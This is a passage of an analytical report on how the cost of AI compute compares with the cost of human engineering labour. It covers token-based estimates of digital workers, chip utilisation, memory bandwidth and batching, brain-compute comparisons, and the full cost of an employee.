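In October 2025, Epoch AI used token counts to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on GPT-5, then its main model. It first estimated how many tokens OpenAI could produce in a day, using two methods. The first started from the chips OpenAI had for running models, equivalent to about 480,000 H100s. At 5% to 30% utilisation, these chips perform about 10^25 FLOP a day, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The second started from ChatGPT's traffic of about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus another 25% from customers who connect their own software to the model, this gives 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

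If each person processes 240,000 tokens a day, 19 trillion tokens are the work of 80 million people. Epoch AI doubted that human and AI tokens were worth the same, so it also used results from METR, an organisation that gives the same software tasks to skilled people and to AI models. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work uses 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens are the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI gave weight to both conversions and estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

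The count covers only tasks that the models of the time could already do. Most jobs also include tasks that GPT-5 could not do with any amount of computation, so the count doesn't mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

If 7 million workers share 10^25 FLOP a day and each works eight hours, each needs 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s while working, which is the implied value of F. With the computation held fixed, the ends of the confidence interval for the number of workers put F at about 10^12 and 9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Even the higher value, which comes from the smallest number of workers, is slightly below Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

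Epoch AI also divided the same computation by the brain's estimated 10^15 FLOP/s, which gives around 100,000 workers. The token-based figure of 7 million is 70 times as many, though Epoch AI described the difference as about 500 times. The brain-based workers think for 24 hours a day and the token-based ones for eight, so over equal hours the two methods differ by a factor of about 20.

### Half a chip-hour per hour of expert labour

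The pseudonymous blogger caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, started from money instead of tokens. In METR's tests, about $80 of model use did roughly as much work as 13 hours of human labour, or about $6 per human hour. These are API prices, which AI companies charge, usually per million tokens, when customers' own software uses a model. Renting an H100 from Amazon's cloud service cost about $12 an hour, so caseymilkweed concluded that half an H100-hour was equivalent to an hour of expert labour on tasks that models could already complete.

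The $6 figure is more reliable than the half chip-hour, which depends on the rental price used. At Amazon's price, $6 pays for half a chip-hour, but at the baseline rent of $2 it pays for three, although the model did the same work. Neither chip-hour figure measures how long the chips were busy, because an API price also has to cover the developer's other costs and any profit. An hour of work at $6 gives R of about 20. Pricing half a chip-hour at $2 would give 125, but that converts dollars to chip-hours at Amazon's price and then back to dollars at the baseline rent.

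caseymilkweed used the half-hour to show how scarce computation was. Nvidia's installed chips at the end of 2024 were equivalent to about 4 million H100s, enough for 8 million workers. Even if models could do every office task, that would have added less than 1% to the world's billion or so knowledge workers. The post expected costs to keep falling at least tenfold a year, which would raise the share to 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027.

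Costs have fallen at least that fast by one measure. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 13 a year. This supports the forecast for work that an older model could already do, but an employer who switches to each new model as it appears pays the new model's price.

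### Agents on the chips shipped through 2027

Li and Bye (2026) count agents instead of tokens in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, an Epoch AI study from October 2026. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, two programs that write software. They estimate how many such sessions could run at once on the AI chips that manufacturers ship from 2025 through 2027.

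It bases the number of chips on memory because the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, limits how many chips manufacturers can make. It converts projected memory shipments into an equivalent number of Nvidia GB300s, a much newer chip than the H100, then multiplies by the number of agents one GB300 can run to get the total. Memory also affects how fast the chips run a model. When a model is writing in a long session, the speed of reading data from memory is usually the limit, not the speed of arithmetic.

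Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the result at 33 to 171 million agents running the best current models. Because the agents would work through nights and weekends, Li and Bye equate their hours with those of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could support about 1.9 billion agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, and these would work as many hours as 8 billion employees. The billion workers that caseymilkweed expected for 2027 fall between the two results. Some of the chips may come into use after 2027, because companies first have to build data centres for them.

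Li and Bye give the value of this labour as yearly revenue, which can be converted to an hourly price. If a fifth of the computation served paying customers at current API prices, it would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. A fifth of the low estimate of 33 million agents is 6.6 million, which would supply 58 billion agent-hours over the 8,760 hours in a year. Dividing $2.6 trillion by that gives $45 per agent-hour. The high estimates, 171 million agents and $5.3 trillion, give $18. Both results assume that the low revenue estimate corresponds to the low number of agents. The opposite pairing would widen the range to $9–$92.

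The hardware can be far cheaper than this. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's own results, in which one GB300 ran 57.5 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents at once. The chip costs a large cloud company $2.31 an hour to own and operate, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, so each agent costs 4 cents an hour.

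An hour of an agent's work is not necessarily worth an hour of a human's, though the comparison with full-time employees treats them as equal. Artificial Analysis, whose benchmark Nvidia used, tests this model at 20, 60 or 180 tokens per second for each agent. At 60 tokens per second, an agent that never waits writes 216,000 tokens an hour. If it needs as many tokens per task as GPT-5 did in METR's tests, in that hour it does work that would take a human between 13 minutes and a little over two hours.

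### Which tokens to count

There is no agreed figure for the speed of human thought in tokens. The *Compute Forecast* for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, describes 500 words per second as 50 times human thinking speed, which implies 10 words per second for a person. Epoch AI's estimate is 6.3. Measuring thought in words is a bigger problem than this gap, because an engineer may look at a drawing and see at once that a part won't fit, without putting the thought into words, while a model may write several pages to reach the same conclusion.

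Counting the tokens a model uses on a task of known length avoids the problem, so METR's figures are a better guide than thinking speed. Those figures are 3 to 33 times the 30,400 tokens of an hour's thought. The conversion still depends on the task, and Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) similarly adjusts its count of 6.8 million digital employees. It estimates that they could write as much code and as many documents as 68 to 680 million people. They would be no faster than humans at operating ordinary desktop software, because agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps there.

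The number of tokens also changes as models change. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and users pay for this text even though they often see little or none of it. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that token prices, adjusted for model quality, fell by about half each year, but the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than tokens became cheaper. A forecast that combines an old model's tokens per task with a new model's price per token will therefore underestimate the cost of machine labour.

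Agents add a lot of reading. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reported that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, compared with 1.4 trillion for human users. Downing also reported that most of the agents' tokens came from rereading text. Rereading needs little new computation if the provider has stored the results of the first reading in a cache. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, found that more than 95% of the text that coding agents read could come from such a cache.

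Caching can greatly reduce F. caseymilkweed quotes figures from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, in which an agent read about 29 million tokens and wrote 499,000 in an eight-hour run. For the model with 100 billion active parameters, counting every token gives F = 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. If 95% of the tokens read come from a cache and require no computation, F is 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 15 times lower. But the cache takes up memory, so the price need not fall by the same factor.

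### Work that models cannot yet do

Token counts have a bias that brain estimates do not. METR's figures describe tasks that models can complete, which are likely to be those where models need the least computation compared with people. The average task in an engineer's week could cost much more, and a task that no model can do has no token count.

This limit still applies to the newest models. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The figure of 33 to 171 million agents therefore measures the hours that the hardware could supply, not the number of employees the agents could replace.

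### Why the token figure is lower than the brain figure

The table below gives the price of an hour's work by each method and the ratio R for an engineer at $125 an hour. The first two rows use the model with 100 billion active parameters. In the rows for agents, an agent-hour counts as a human hour.

| One hour of work | Priced at | Cost | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,400 tokens, at human thinking speed | Baseline chip at peak speed | $0.003 | 37,000 |
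| 100,000 to 1 million tokens, as in METR's tasks | Baseline chip at peak speed | $0.01 to $0.11 | 11,000 to 1,100 |
| 100,000 to 1 million tokens, as in METR's tasks | API price of $10 per million | $1 to $10 | 125 to 12.5 |
| METR's tasks, at $80 for 13 human hours | API price | $6 | 20 |
| One DeepSeek V4 Pro agent | Cost of owning a GB300 | $0.04 | 3,100 |
| One agent running a top model | API price | $18 to $45 | 7 to 2.8 |
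| A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | Baseline chip at peak speed | $2 | 62.5 |

At equal chip prices, METR's tasks need 18 to 180 times less computation than the brain estimate implies. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s and thinks 8.4 tokens a second uses 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP per token, 600 times as much as the model. The difference is smaller over a whole task because the model uses 3 to 33 times as many tokens as the brain to finish it.

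Several things could explain why the model uses so little computation per token. The brain uses some of its computation to run the body, though Byrnes guesses only about half. Models may also be more efficient than brains at working with text. Or the difference may come mostly from the choice of tasks, in which case F will rise as larger models, writing more tokens, take on the harder parts of the job. Epoch AI's figures weakly support this last explanation. Work that takes a human an hour cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5 in 2025. A year later, running a top agent for an hour cost $18 to $45, but the newer agent may do more than an hour of human work in that time.

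The choice of price now matters as much as the choice of F. A million tokens cost 11 cents on a fully utilised chip and $10 at API prices, about 90 times as much. Low utilisation explains a factor of 3 to 20 if chips do run at 5% to 30% utilisation. The developer's other costs and profit presumably account for much of the rest.

The cost also depends on the type of chip, even when F stays the same. An H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory, runs only 1.4 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents at once in Nvidia's results. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of owning an H200 at $1.22 an hour, so each agent costs 87 cents an hour, about 22 times as much as on a GB300. Counting FLOP alone misses much of the improvement in chips. Across the industry, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

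## Hardware specialisation and the gap between peak and usable speed

The baseline sets u to 1, which assumes that a chip always runs at its peak speed. Brown disputed this assumption in the 2002 calculation. He pointed out in his reply to Eder that the parts list paired a processor's theoretical peak speed with a lot of relatively slow memory, which would cut the speed of a real program by a factor of four or more. Memory costing three times as much might have helped, but in his experience the speed would still have been quite far below the peak.

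Brown thought the network would matter far more than the processors. He considered it likely that intelligence requires many machines to exchange results constantly, and if so, the speed of the connections between them determines how much of their power a program can use. Networks were also improving more slowly than processors, so a forecast based on falling processor prices would be too optimistic. He also questioned counting floating-point operations, because integer arithmetic might be more relevant to AI. He called the calculation a "moderately naive metric".

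A factor of four widens Eder's gap from 13 to about 53. Closing the wider gap would take two more doublings of performance per dollar, or about two more years at the pace Eder expected. The shortfall can be far larger on current chips, and memory is still the main reason.

### What the peak figure assumes

An H100 contains 132 processing units. Each can perform 4,096 FLOP per clock cycle with 16-bit numbers, and the clock runs at up to 1.83 billion cycles a second. Multiplying these gives 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which the baseline rounds to 10^15. Real chips don't sustain that clock speed under heavy load. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of an H100 at Nvidia while it only multiplied large matrices (grids of numbers), the job that suits it best. To stay within its power and heat limits, the chip slowed its clock to an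 average of 1.35 billion cycles a second, 74% of the maximum.

The 4,096 FLOP per cycle come from tensor cores, which are circuits that can only multiply matrices. The chip's general-purpose circuits perform 256 per cycle, so a program whose work can't be written as matrix multiplication can reach at most a sixteenth of the peak speed.

Some advertised speeds are twice the chip's ordinary peak. Nvidia specifies 360 PFLOP/s for a rack of 72 GB200s, a newer chip than the H100, but this assumes that half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a regular pattern, which the chip can skip. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) notes that the figure is half as large for ordinary matrices. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that nobody used the zero-skipping feature on a model's parameters, because it meant deleting some of them and retraining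 the model.

### Why memory sets the pace

A language model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before. For every token, the chip has to fetch all the active parameters from memory, because the storage beside its arithmetic circuits can hold only a tiny part of them. At 16-bit precision, each parameter takes up 2 bytes and the chip performs 2 FLOP with it, or 1 FLOP per byte fetched.

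A GB200 has a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for ordinary 16-bit matrices. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read from memory, is 8 × 10^12 bytes per second, going by the figure for a server of eight such chips in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. The chip therefore has to do about 312 FLOP for each byte it reads to reach its peak. A workload that does only 1 FLOP per byte can reach at most 1/312 of the peak, or 0.3%.

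The remedy is batching, or serving many users at once. The chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for every user's next token. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) shows that for a single matrix at 16-bit precision, the number of FLOP per byte equals the number of users in the batch.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, writes the time for one step as the larger of two times, assuming that the chip can read and calculate simultaneously. For a model with N parameters of s bytes each, a batch of b users, and a chip with bandwidth B and peak speed P,

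time per token = the larger of (s × N / B) and (2 × N × b / P).

The first term is the time to read the parameters, which is fixed. The second is the time for the arithmetic, which grows with the number of users. They are equal when b = s × P / (2 × B), which for the GB200 at 16-bit precision is again 312.

One example is a model with 40 billion parameters, all of them active, that takes up 80 GB. The GB200 reads those 80 GB in 10 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one user takes 0.032 milliseconds. The costs below use $1.86 an hour, SemiAnalysis' estimate of what a large cloud company pays to own and run the chip.

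| Users in the batch | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Utilisation | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 100 | 0.3% | $5.17 |
| 32 | 10 ms | 100 | 3,200 | 10% | $0.16 |
| 312 | 10 ms | 100 | 31,200 | 100% | $0.017 |
| 625 | 20 ms | 50 | 31,250 | 100% | $0.017 |

Up to 312 users, each additional one is nearly free, and nobody waits longer. Beyond that, everyone waits longer and the provider saves nothing.

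Processing a prompt is much more efficient than generating an answer, because the chip has all the prompt's tokens from the start and can process thousands of them with each parameter it fetches. Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, measured this on an H100 with four models. In the main matrix multiplications, the chip's counter showed 92.0% of peak throughput during prompt processing and 7.9% during generation for one to eight users. The 7.9% overstates the useful work, because the H100 multiplies in blocks of 64 rows. With one user, it fills 63 of those rows with zeros, and the counter includes the work on them. In one such multiplication, useful work came to about 0.11% of peak.

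In the same measurements, throughput during reading was only 22.6% of peak when nearly all of a prompt came from a cache. Caching lowers F, but it also lowers u, because the reading it avoids is the work the chip does most efficiently. The saving is therefore proportionally smaller than the fall in F.

### Why batching falls short of the ideal

Users in a batch share the model's parameters but not each other's conversations. In a step called attention, which relates a new token to the text before it, the chip must read the stored results for each user's text, so the amount it reads grows with the number of users and the length of their texts. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) identified attention as the main cause of slowdown in large batches. The memory was busy for most of each step, while average use of the arithmetic circuits was well below half. When Siavashi and colleagues raised the batch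 from 1 to 32 for a model with 14 billion parameters and texts of 16,384 tokens, the chip's time per token fell from 10.10 to 2.38 milliseconds. The chip was therefore 4.2 times faster with a batch 32 times larger, and attention took half of the remaining time.

The stored text also takes up memory. A 32-billion-parameter model occupied 62 GB of the chip's 94 GB, which left room for only four texts of that length.

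Models that use only some of their parameters for each token need even larger batches. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, but different tokens use different parameters, so the chip may have to load nearly all of them for a large batch (Aleph Alpha, *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model*, 2025). It then reads 18 times as many parameters as each token uses. On the GB200 at 16-bit precision, this raises the break-even batch size from 312 to about 5,700.

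Finally, chips don't reach their peak memory bandwidth either. In *RPU*, Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) ran a 70-billion-parameter model on four H100s with 32 users and found that the chips used 32% of that bandwidth while generating text. The model's matrices, split across the chips, were too small to use the full bandwidth, and the chips lost time starting each operation and exchanging results.

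### Measured utilisation

Developers can arrange training so that the chip always has large matrices to multiply, but utilisation is still modest. Pedersen and colleagues report an average of about 20% over two weeks on a group of Nvidia's internal clusters, compared with the 35–50% that the industry considers healthy. A separate set of 608 training jobs on H100s averaged 25.1%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% on B300 chips once training was running steadily, and 18% including the slow steps after restarts.

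Higher utilisation figures may be overstated. The software reported 54% for one of the jobs at Nvidia, but it had overcounted the model's FLOP about threefold, and the corrected figure was 18%. On another job, turning off a debugging option that had been left on raised utilisation by a factor of 2.5.

For a cost ratio, utilisation while running a model matters more. The best evidence is from DeepSeek, which published a day's figures for its whole service in early 2025. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* reports them, and they contain enough information to work out u:

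- The service read 608 billion tokens, of which 342 billion came from a cache, and wrote 168 billion. It therefore had to process 434 billion tokens.
- With 37 billion active parameters, each token takes 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP, so the day's work was 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP.
- The chips cost $87,072 at $2 per chip-hour, which means 43,536 chip-hours. They were H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same 16-bit peak, and could have performed 1.55 × 10^23 FLOP in that time.

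Dividing the work by the capacity gives u = 0.21. The price per chip-hour happens to be the same as in the baseline.

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis runs DeepSeek R1, a model of the same size, on many kinds of hardware. Its test uses prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The table shows the throughput from its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* and *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* as a share of each chip's 16-bit peak, counting both prompt and answer tokens.

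| Chip | Operating point | Tokens per second per chip | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 50 tokens per second for each user | 74 | 0.006 |
| H100 | Highest throughput | 1,376 | 0.10 |
| H200 | 50 tokens per second for each user | 982 | 0.07 |
| H200 | Highest throughput | 2,965 | 0.22 |
| B300 | 50 tokens per second for each user | 1,779 | 0.06 |
| B300 | Highest throughput | 15,868 | 0.52 |

The H100's utilisation of 0.006 is probably lower than a well-tuned system would achieve. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* implies about 550 tokens per second at nearly the same speed per user, or u = 0.04. All these tests used 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. The chips have higher peak speeds for those formats, and utilisation measured against those peaks would be at most half as high.

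### Lower precision and newer chips

Using fewer bits per number lets a chip perform more operations per second and reduces the bytes it must fetch for each parameter. An H100's peak doubles to about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, and the GB200 also supports 4-bit numbers. However, the lower precision can make a model less accurate.

Lower-precision arithmetic comes close to its theoretical speedup when a chip only multiplies large matrices. On a GB200, Pedersen and colleagues found that 8-bit arithmetic was 1.8 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and 4-bit arithmetic 3.4 times as fast, compared with specified speedups of 2 and 4. But in a training run on 6,144 of these chips, throughput stayed roughly the same when the developers switched from a mixture of precisions to 16-bit alone. Something other than arithmetic must have limited that run, so the higher peak speed of the faster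 formats did not increase its usable speed.

Nvidia's newest generation of chips, Rubin, can store a parameter in about 3 bits. Each group of 512 parameters shares a table of eight values, and each parameter is stored as a number from 0 to 7 that selects one of them. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that this would shrink the 2.8 trillion parameters of the Chinese model Kimi K3 from about 1,490 GB to 1,094 GB. When reading from memory limits speed, having fewer bytes to read allows the chip to produce more tokens per second.

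Cost per token can improve much more than peak FLOP per dollar. When each user gets 54 tokens per second, DeepSeek R1 costs $0.59 per million tokens on an H100 and $0.082 on a GB200, according to SemiAnalysis. The GB200 is therefore 7 times cheaper per token, though it offers only 1.6 times as many peak 16-bit FLOP per dollar. The remaining factor of 4.5 comes from utilisation, u, which rises from 0.04 to 0.19. The GB200 system links 72 chips closely enough to work on one model, and in this test it served about 1,550 requests at once, compared with 95 on the H100s. At 100 tokens per second for each user, the GB200 is 20 times cheaper per token.

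Ibarra and colleagues estimate that Rubin's cost per output token is about 1.5 times lower than a GB200's at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, and 3 times lower at 200 to 250. Their figures rely on tests that the cloud company CoreWeave ran on a pre-production machine and that SemiAnalysis had not verified. Nvidia claims a tenfold gain, but that is per unit of electricity and compares Rubin with a GB200 running software from 2025.

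### Chips built for running models

Groq and Cerebras address the memory limit by making chips that keep a model's parameters in SRAM, which is very fast memory on the chip itself. Cerebras's CS-3 reads from its SRAM at 21 × 10^15 bytes per second, about 2,600 times the bandwidth of a GB200, so it can generate text quickly for a single user without batching many requests together.

But SRAM takes up a lot of space. One CS-3 uses a whole silicon wafer and holds 44 GB, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs four CS-3s or hundreds of Groq's chips. Adiletta and colleagues propose a compromise that places stacks of conventional memory, with less capacity but the same bandwidth, beside many small processors. In their simulations, this design had up to 18.6 times the throughput of H100s with the same power budget, but nobody has measured it on real hardware.

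Specialised chips also carry a commercial risk. A company with general AI chips can move them between reading prompts, serving large batches and giving fast answers as demand changes, while a company that buys chips for fast answers has to predict that demand. SemiAnalysis found that new software could generate up to 494 tokens per second on eight ordinary B200s, 3.6 times the best earlier result at the same precision, although it served only one request at a time.

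Developers design models to suit particular chips, just as chip designers adapt their hardware to models. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel says that DeepSeek chose the dimensions of its V3 model to suit the H100's generation of chips, and that Google's TPUs run it badly even though they are excellent for other models. Chips with the same peak speed can therefore differ greatly in usable speed on a given model, depending on which chip the developer designed it for.

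### The brain's specialisation

Unlike a chip with separate memory, the brain stores each connection strength in the synapse that applies it, so it never has to fetch its parameters from elsewhere. Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, but if it uses each connection strength only once after fetching it, the speed of its memory limits it to about 1 trillion. geohot estimates that a brain performs 20 PFLOP/s, and calculates that a machine copying it directly would need 20,000 A100s at this lower speed, instead of 64 at peak, before any allowance for learning. Batching would help only if many copies of the same brain ran together, as in Cannell's example. Engineers avoid the memory slowdown by choosing programs that suit their chips, which is why language models consist mostly of large matrix multiplications.

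### Pricing the brain by its connections

In 2015, AI Impacts tried using traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit that measures communication instead of arithmetic. The benchmark has a supercomputer search a huge random network, moving from each point to all its neighbours, and counts the connections it follows per second. Almost every step leads to an unpredictable place in memory or on another machine, so the score depends more on moving data than on calculating.

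AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates the brain's performance in traversed edges per second (TEPS), counting each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversed edge. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, the brain performs at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The best supercomputer of the time reached 0.23 × 10^14 TEPS. A billion TEPS cost $0.26 an hour, so matching the brain cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts guessed that this price was falling tenfold every four years and would reach $100 an hour in seven to thirteen years, between about 2022 and 2028.

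The case for the unit is that spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance communication and are easier to count than its "operations", and that the brain uses much of its energy and mass for communication. The comparison assumes that following a connection in the benchmark takes about as much work as passing on a spike, and that the two networks are similar enough to compare. Each point in the benchmark has about 32 connections, while a neuron has thousands, but AI Impacts expected this difference to have only a small effect.

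The two methods count almost the same events, even though these prices look incompatible with the $100 an hour that 10^15 FLOP/s cost in 2015. Carlsmith's synapse count also starts from spikes arriving at synapses. If each of AI Impacts' spikes takes one FLOP, the brain needs 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which would have cost $1.80 to $64 an hour at the 2015 rate. The entire difference arises because following one connection cost about 2,600 times as much as one FLOP. A FLOP was cheap because the machine had the numbers ready, whereas following a connection meant finding a few bytes in a vast memory and using them only once.

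FLOP, corrected for utilisation, suits language models better than traversed edges per second (TEPS), because their parameters are stored in memory in a known order and each one is read once for a whole batch of users. TEPS would suit a program that passed individual spikes between neurons, like the simulation that ran at 1.1% of peak on the LineShine supercomputer. When a language model writes text for a single user, the chip still reads the parameters in order but uses each only once per read, so memory bandwidth is the most informative unit.

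### A range for u

If the machine engineer is a program like today's language models, and its provider has enough users to fill large batches, a u between 0.05 and 0.3 is defensible. DeepSeek's whole service reached 0.21, and most of SemiAnalysis' results are within this range. At u = 0.3, the baseline's machine hour costs $6.67 and R falls from 62.5 to about 19. R is 12.5 at u = 0.2 and about 3 at u = 0.05.

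The machine costs more than the human when u drops below 0.016. An employer who rented a whole chip to run a single agent would use only 1/312 of its peak speed, giving an R of 0.2, so the human would cost a fifth as much as the machine. The machine's advantage therefore depends on sharing the hardware with hundreds of other users or having hundreds of tasks to run at once.

The type of chip matters as much as the range. At SemiAnalysis' ownership costs and 54 tokens per second per user, 10^15 useful FLOP/s cost about $29 an hour on H100s and $4 on GB200s, which makes R about 4 on H100s and 31 on GB200s. Prices per token or per agent already include the effect of low utilisation, so only estimates that start from a chip's peak speed need correcting by u.

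## Working hours and the full cost of an employee

The baseline cost of an hour of engineering, $125, is $250,000 a year divided by 2,000 hours, both round numbers. Official pay statistics are a good check on both. Time-use surveys of software engineers give some idea of e, the productive share of paid hours, which the baseline sets to 1.

### From salary to full cost

The median US software developer earned $135,980 a year as of May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. The lowest-paid tenth earned less than $82,460, and the highest-paid tenth earned more than $214,670.

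Employers also pay taxes and benefits. Benefits made up 30.0% of private employers' labour costs in June 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026). Wages made up the other 70%, so benefits were equal to 43% of wages. Adding 43% to a salary would overstate the full cost of an employee, because the Bureau counts paid leave as a benefit, and a yearly salary already includes pay for holidays and sick days.

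The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) has the detail to correct for this. In March 2026, professional workers in private industry, a group that includes nurses as well as developers, cost their employers $72.99 for each hour worked:

- $50.53 was the wage for that hour.
- $6.76 was paid leave.
- $15.70 was everything else, such as insurance, pensions, bonuses and payroll taxes.

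A yearly salary covers the wage and the leave, or $57.29, so the other $15.70 adds 27%. The median developer therefore costs about $173,000.

This still leaves out management and equipment. The Bureau gives a median salary of $175,140 for managers of computer and information systems. If we add the same 27% and assume that one manager supervises eight engineers, each engineer's share of the manager is about $28,000. That brings W to about $201,000 for the median developer, not counting equipment such as a computer and a desk.

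By the same arithmetic, the baseline's $250,000 corresponds to a salary of about $174,000, well above the median but below the top tenth. *The industrialization of IT*, a 2025 blog post, reached $250,000 by adding 30% to the $190,000 it gives as entry-level pay in San Francisco.

### Paid hours and productive hours

The Bureau converts yearly pay to hourly pay by assuming 2,080 paid hours, or 52 weeks of 40 hours. Paid leave accounts for 12% of a professional's salary, so about 1,835 of those hours are worked. The average American worker worked 1,822 hours in 2016, according to OECD figures in *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table from the Japanese labour research institute JILPT. The OECD average includes part-time workers, so full-time engineers probably work somewhat longer, and the baseline's 2,000 hours is reasonable.

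The productive share is much harder to estimate. Published figures for the share of time developers spend on code range from 11% to more than 60%, mostly because researchers define the activity differently. The table shows how each figure would change the baseline's hourly cost of $125 and its cost ratio of 62.5.

| Activity counted as productive | Share of working time | Cost per productive hour | R |
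|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (Kumar and colleagues) | 11% | $1,136 | 568 |
| Writing new code (Houck and colleagues) | 15% | $833 | 417 |
| New code, testing and debugging (Houck and colleagues) | 25–30% | $500 to $417 | 250 to 208 |
| Writing code, debugging and running tests (SAP developers) | 53% | $236 | 118 |
| Coding in a broad sense (*Knowledge Activation*) | over 60% | under $208 | under 104 |

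The lowest figure comes from *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which asked Microsoft developers how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities over the previous five working days. Meetings and other communication took about 12% of their time, coding 11%, debugging 9%, design 6% and code review 5%. Only 484 of the 6,000 people invited gave complete answers, and the survey took place during a company-wide security campaign, which may have taken time away from normal work. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026), also from Microsoft, takes its 15% from earlier research.

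The SAP figure comes from *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), in which 21 developers estimated that they spent 29% of their week writing code, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. They also logged their tasks for three days, and 41.6% of the 445 entries were mainly development work. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) compares several such surveys and notes that the share exceeds 60% when "coding" includes related activities such as debugging and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does).

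AI tools are changing these shares too. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), about 80% of engineers said they now spent less time writing code. A forecaster who counts only time spent writing code as productive would conclude that engineers are becoming less productive and more expensive, when AI tools may just be writing more of the code for them.

The right share depends on what the machine takes over. If it only writes code, the employer still pays the engineer to debug, review and attend meetings. Each hour of the engineer's coding that it replaces saves one paid hour, worth $125. The figure of $833 would be right only if the other 85% of the job disappeared as well. A broad definition is therefore safer, and 53% is a reasonable choice for a machine that writes, debugs and tests code. The share should be higher for a machine that also does design and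 code review.

The median developer has 973 productive hours a year, which is 53% of 1,835 hours. At a full cost of $201,000, each productive hour costs $207, compared with $97 for a paid hour, and R rises from 48 to 103. For the $250,000 engineer, a productive hour costs $257 and R is 128, about twice the baseline.

### The double-counting error

A machine that never stops can work up to 4.4 times as many hours as a person, an advantage that forecasters can easily count twice.

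Suppose a company owns a chip that costs $17,520 a year. If the chip runs only during office hours, each of its 2,000 hours costs $8.76. If it runs all year, each of its 8,760 hours costs $2. A price of $2 per chip-hour therefore already includes the benefit of running at night. Multiplying the baseline's R of 62.5 by about 4.4 would give 274, which would be correct only if the chip ran about 38,000 hours a year.

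The factor does belong in a comparison of yearly costs. A salary of $250,000 is 14.3 times the chip's yearly cost of $17,520, and the chip runs for 4.4 times as many hours as the engineer works, so R is 14.3 × 4.4, or about 62.5 again.

As with rents, a customer who pays by the token gets no lower price by running the model at night, though the work may finish sooner. *The industrialization of IT* calculated the cost of sending a request to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro every 15 seconds, day and night. Each request of 50,000 tokens, with an answer of 5,000, cost 11 cents, which adds up to $237,000 over a year. That is nearly the same as the cost of the engineer, although according to the post the engineer would probably get more done. Per hour, the model costs $27 and the engineer $125, so R is 4.6. If the company sends requests only during office hours, its bill falls to $54,000, but R is still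 4.6.

### Three conventions for the extra hours

Eder, AI Impacts and Dwarkesh Patel each treat the extra hours differently. The last column of the table shows the result of each method for the baseline's engineer and chip.

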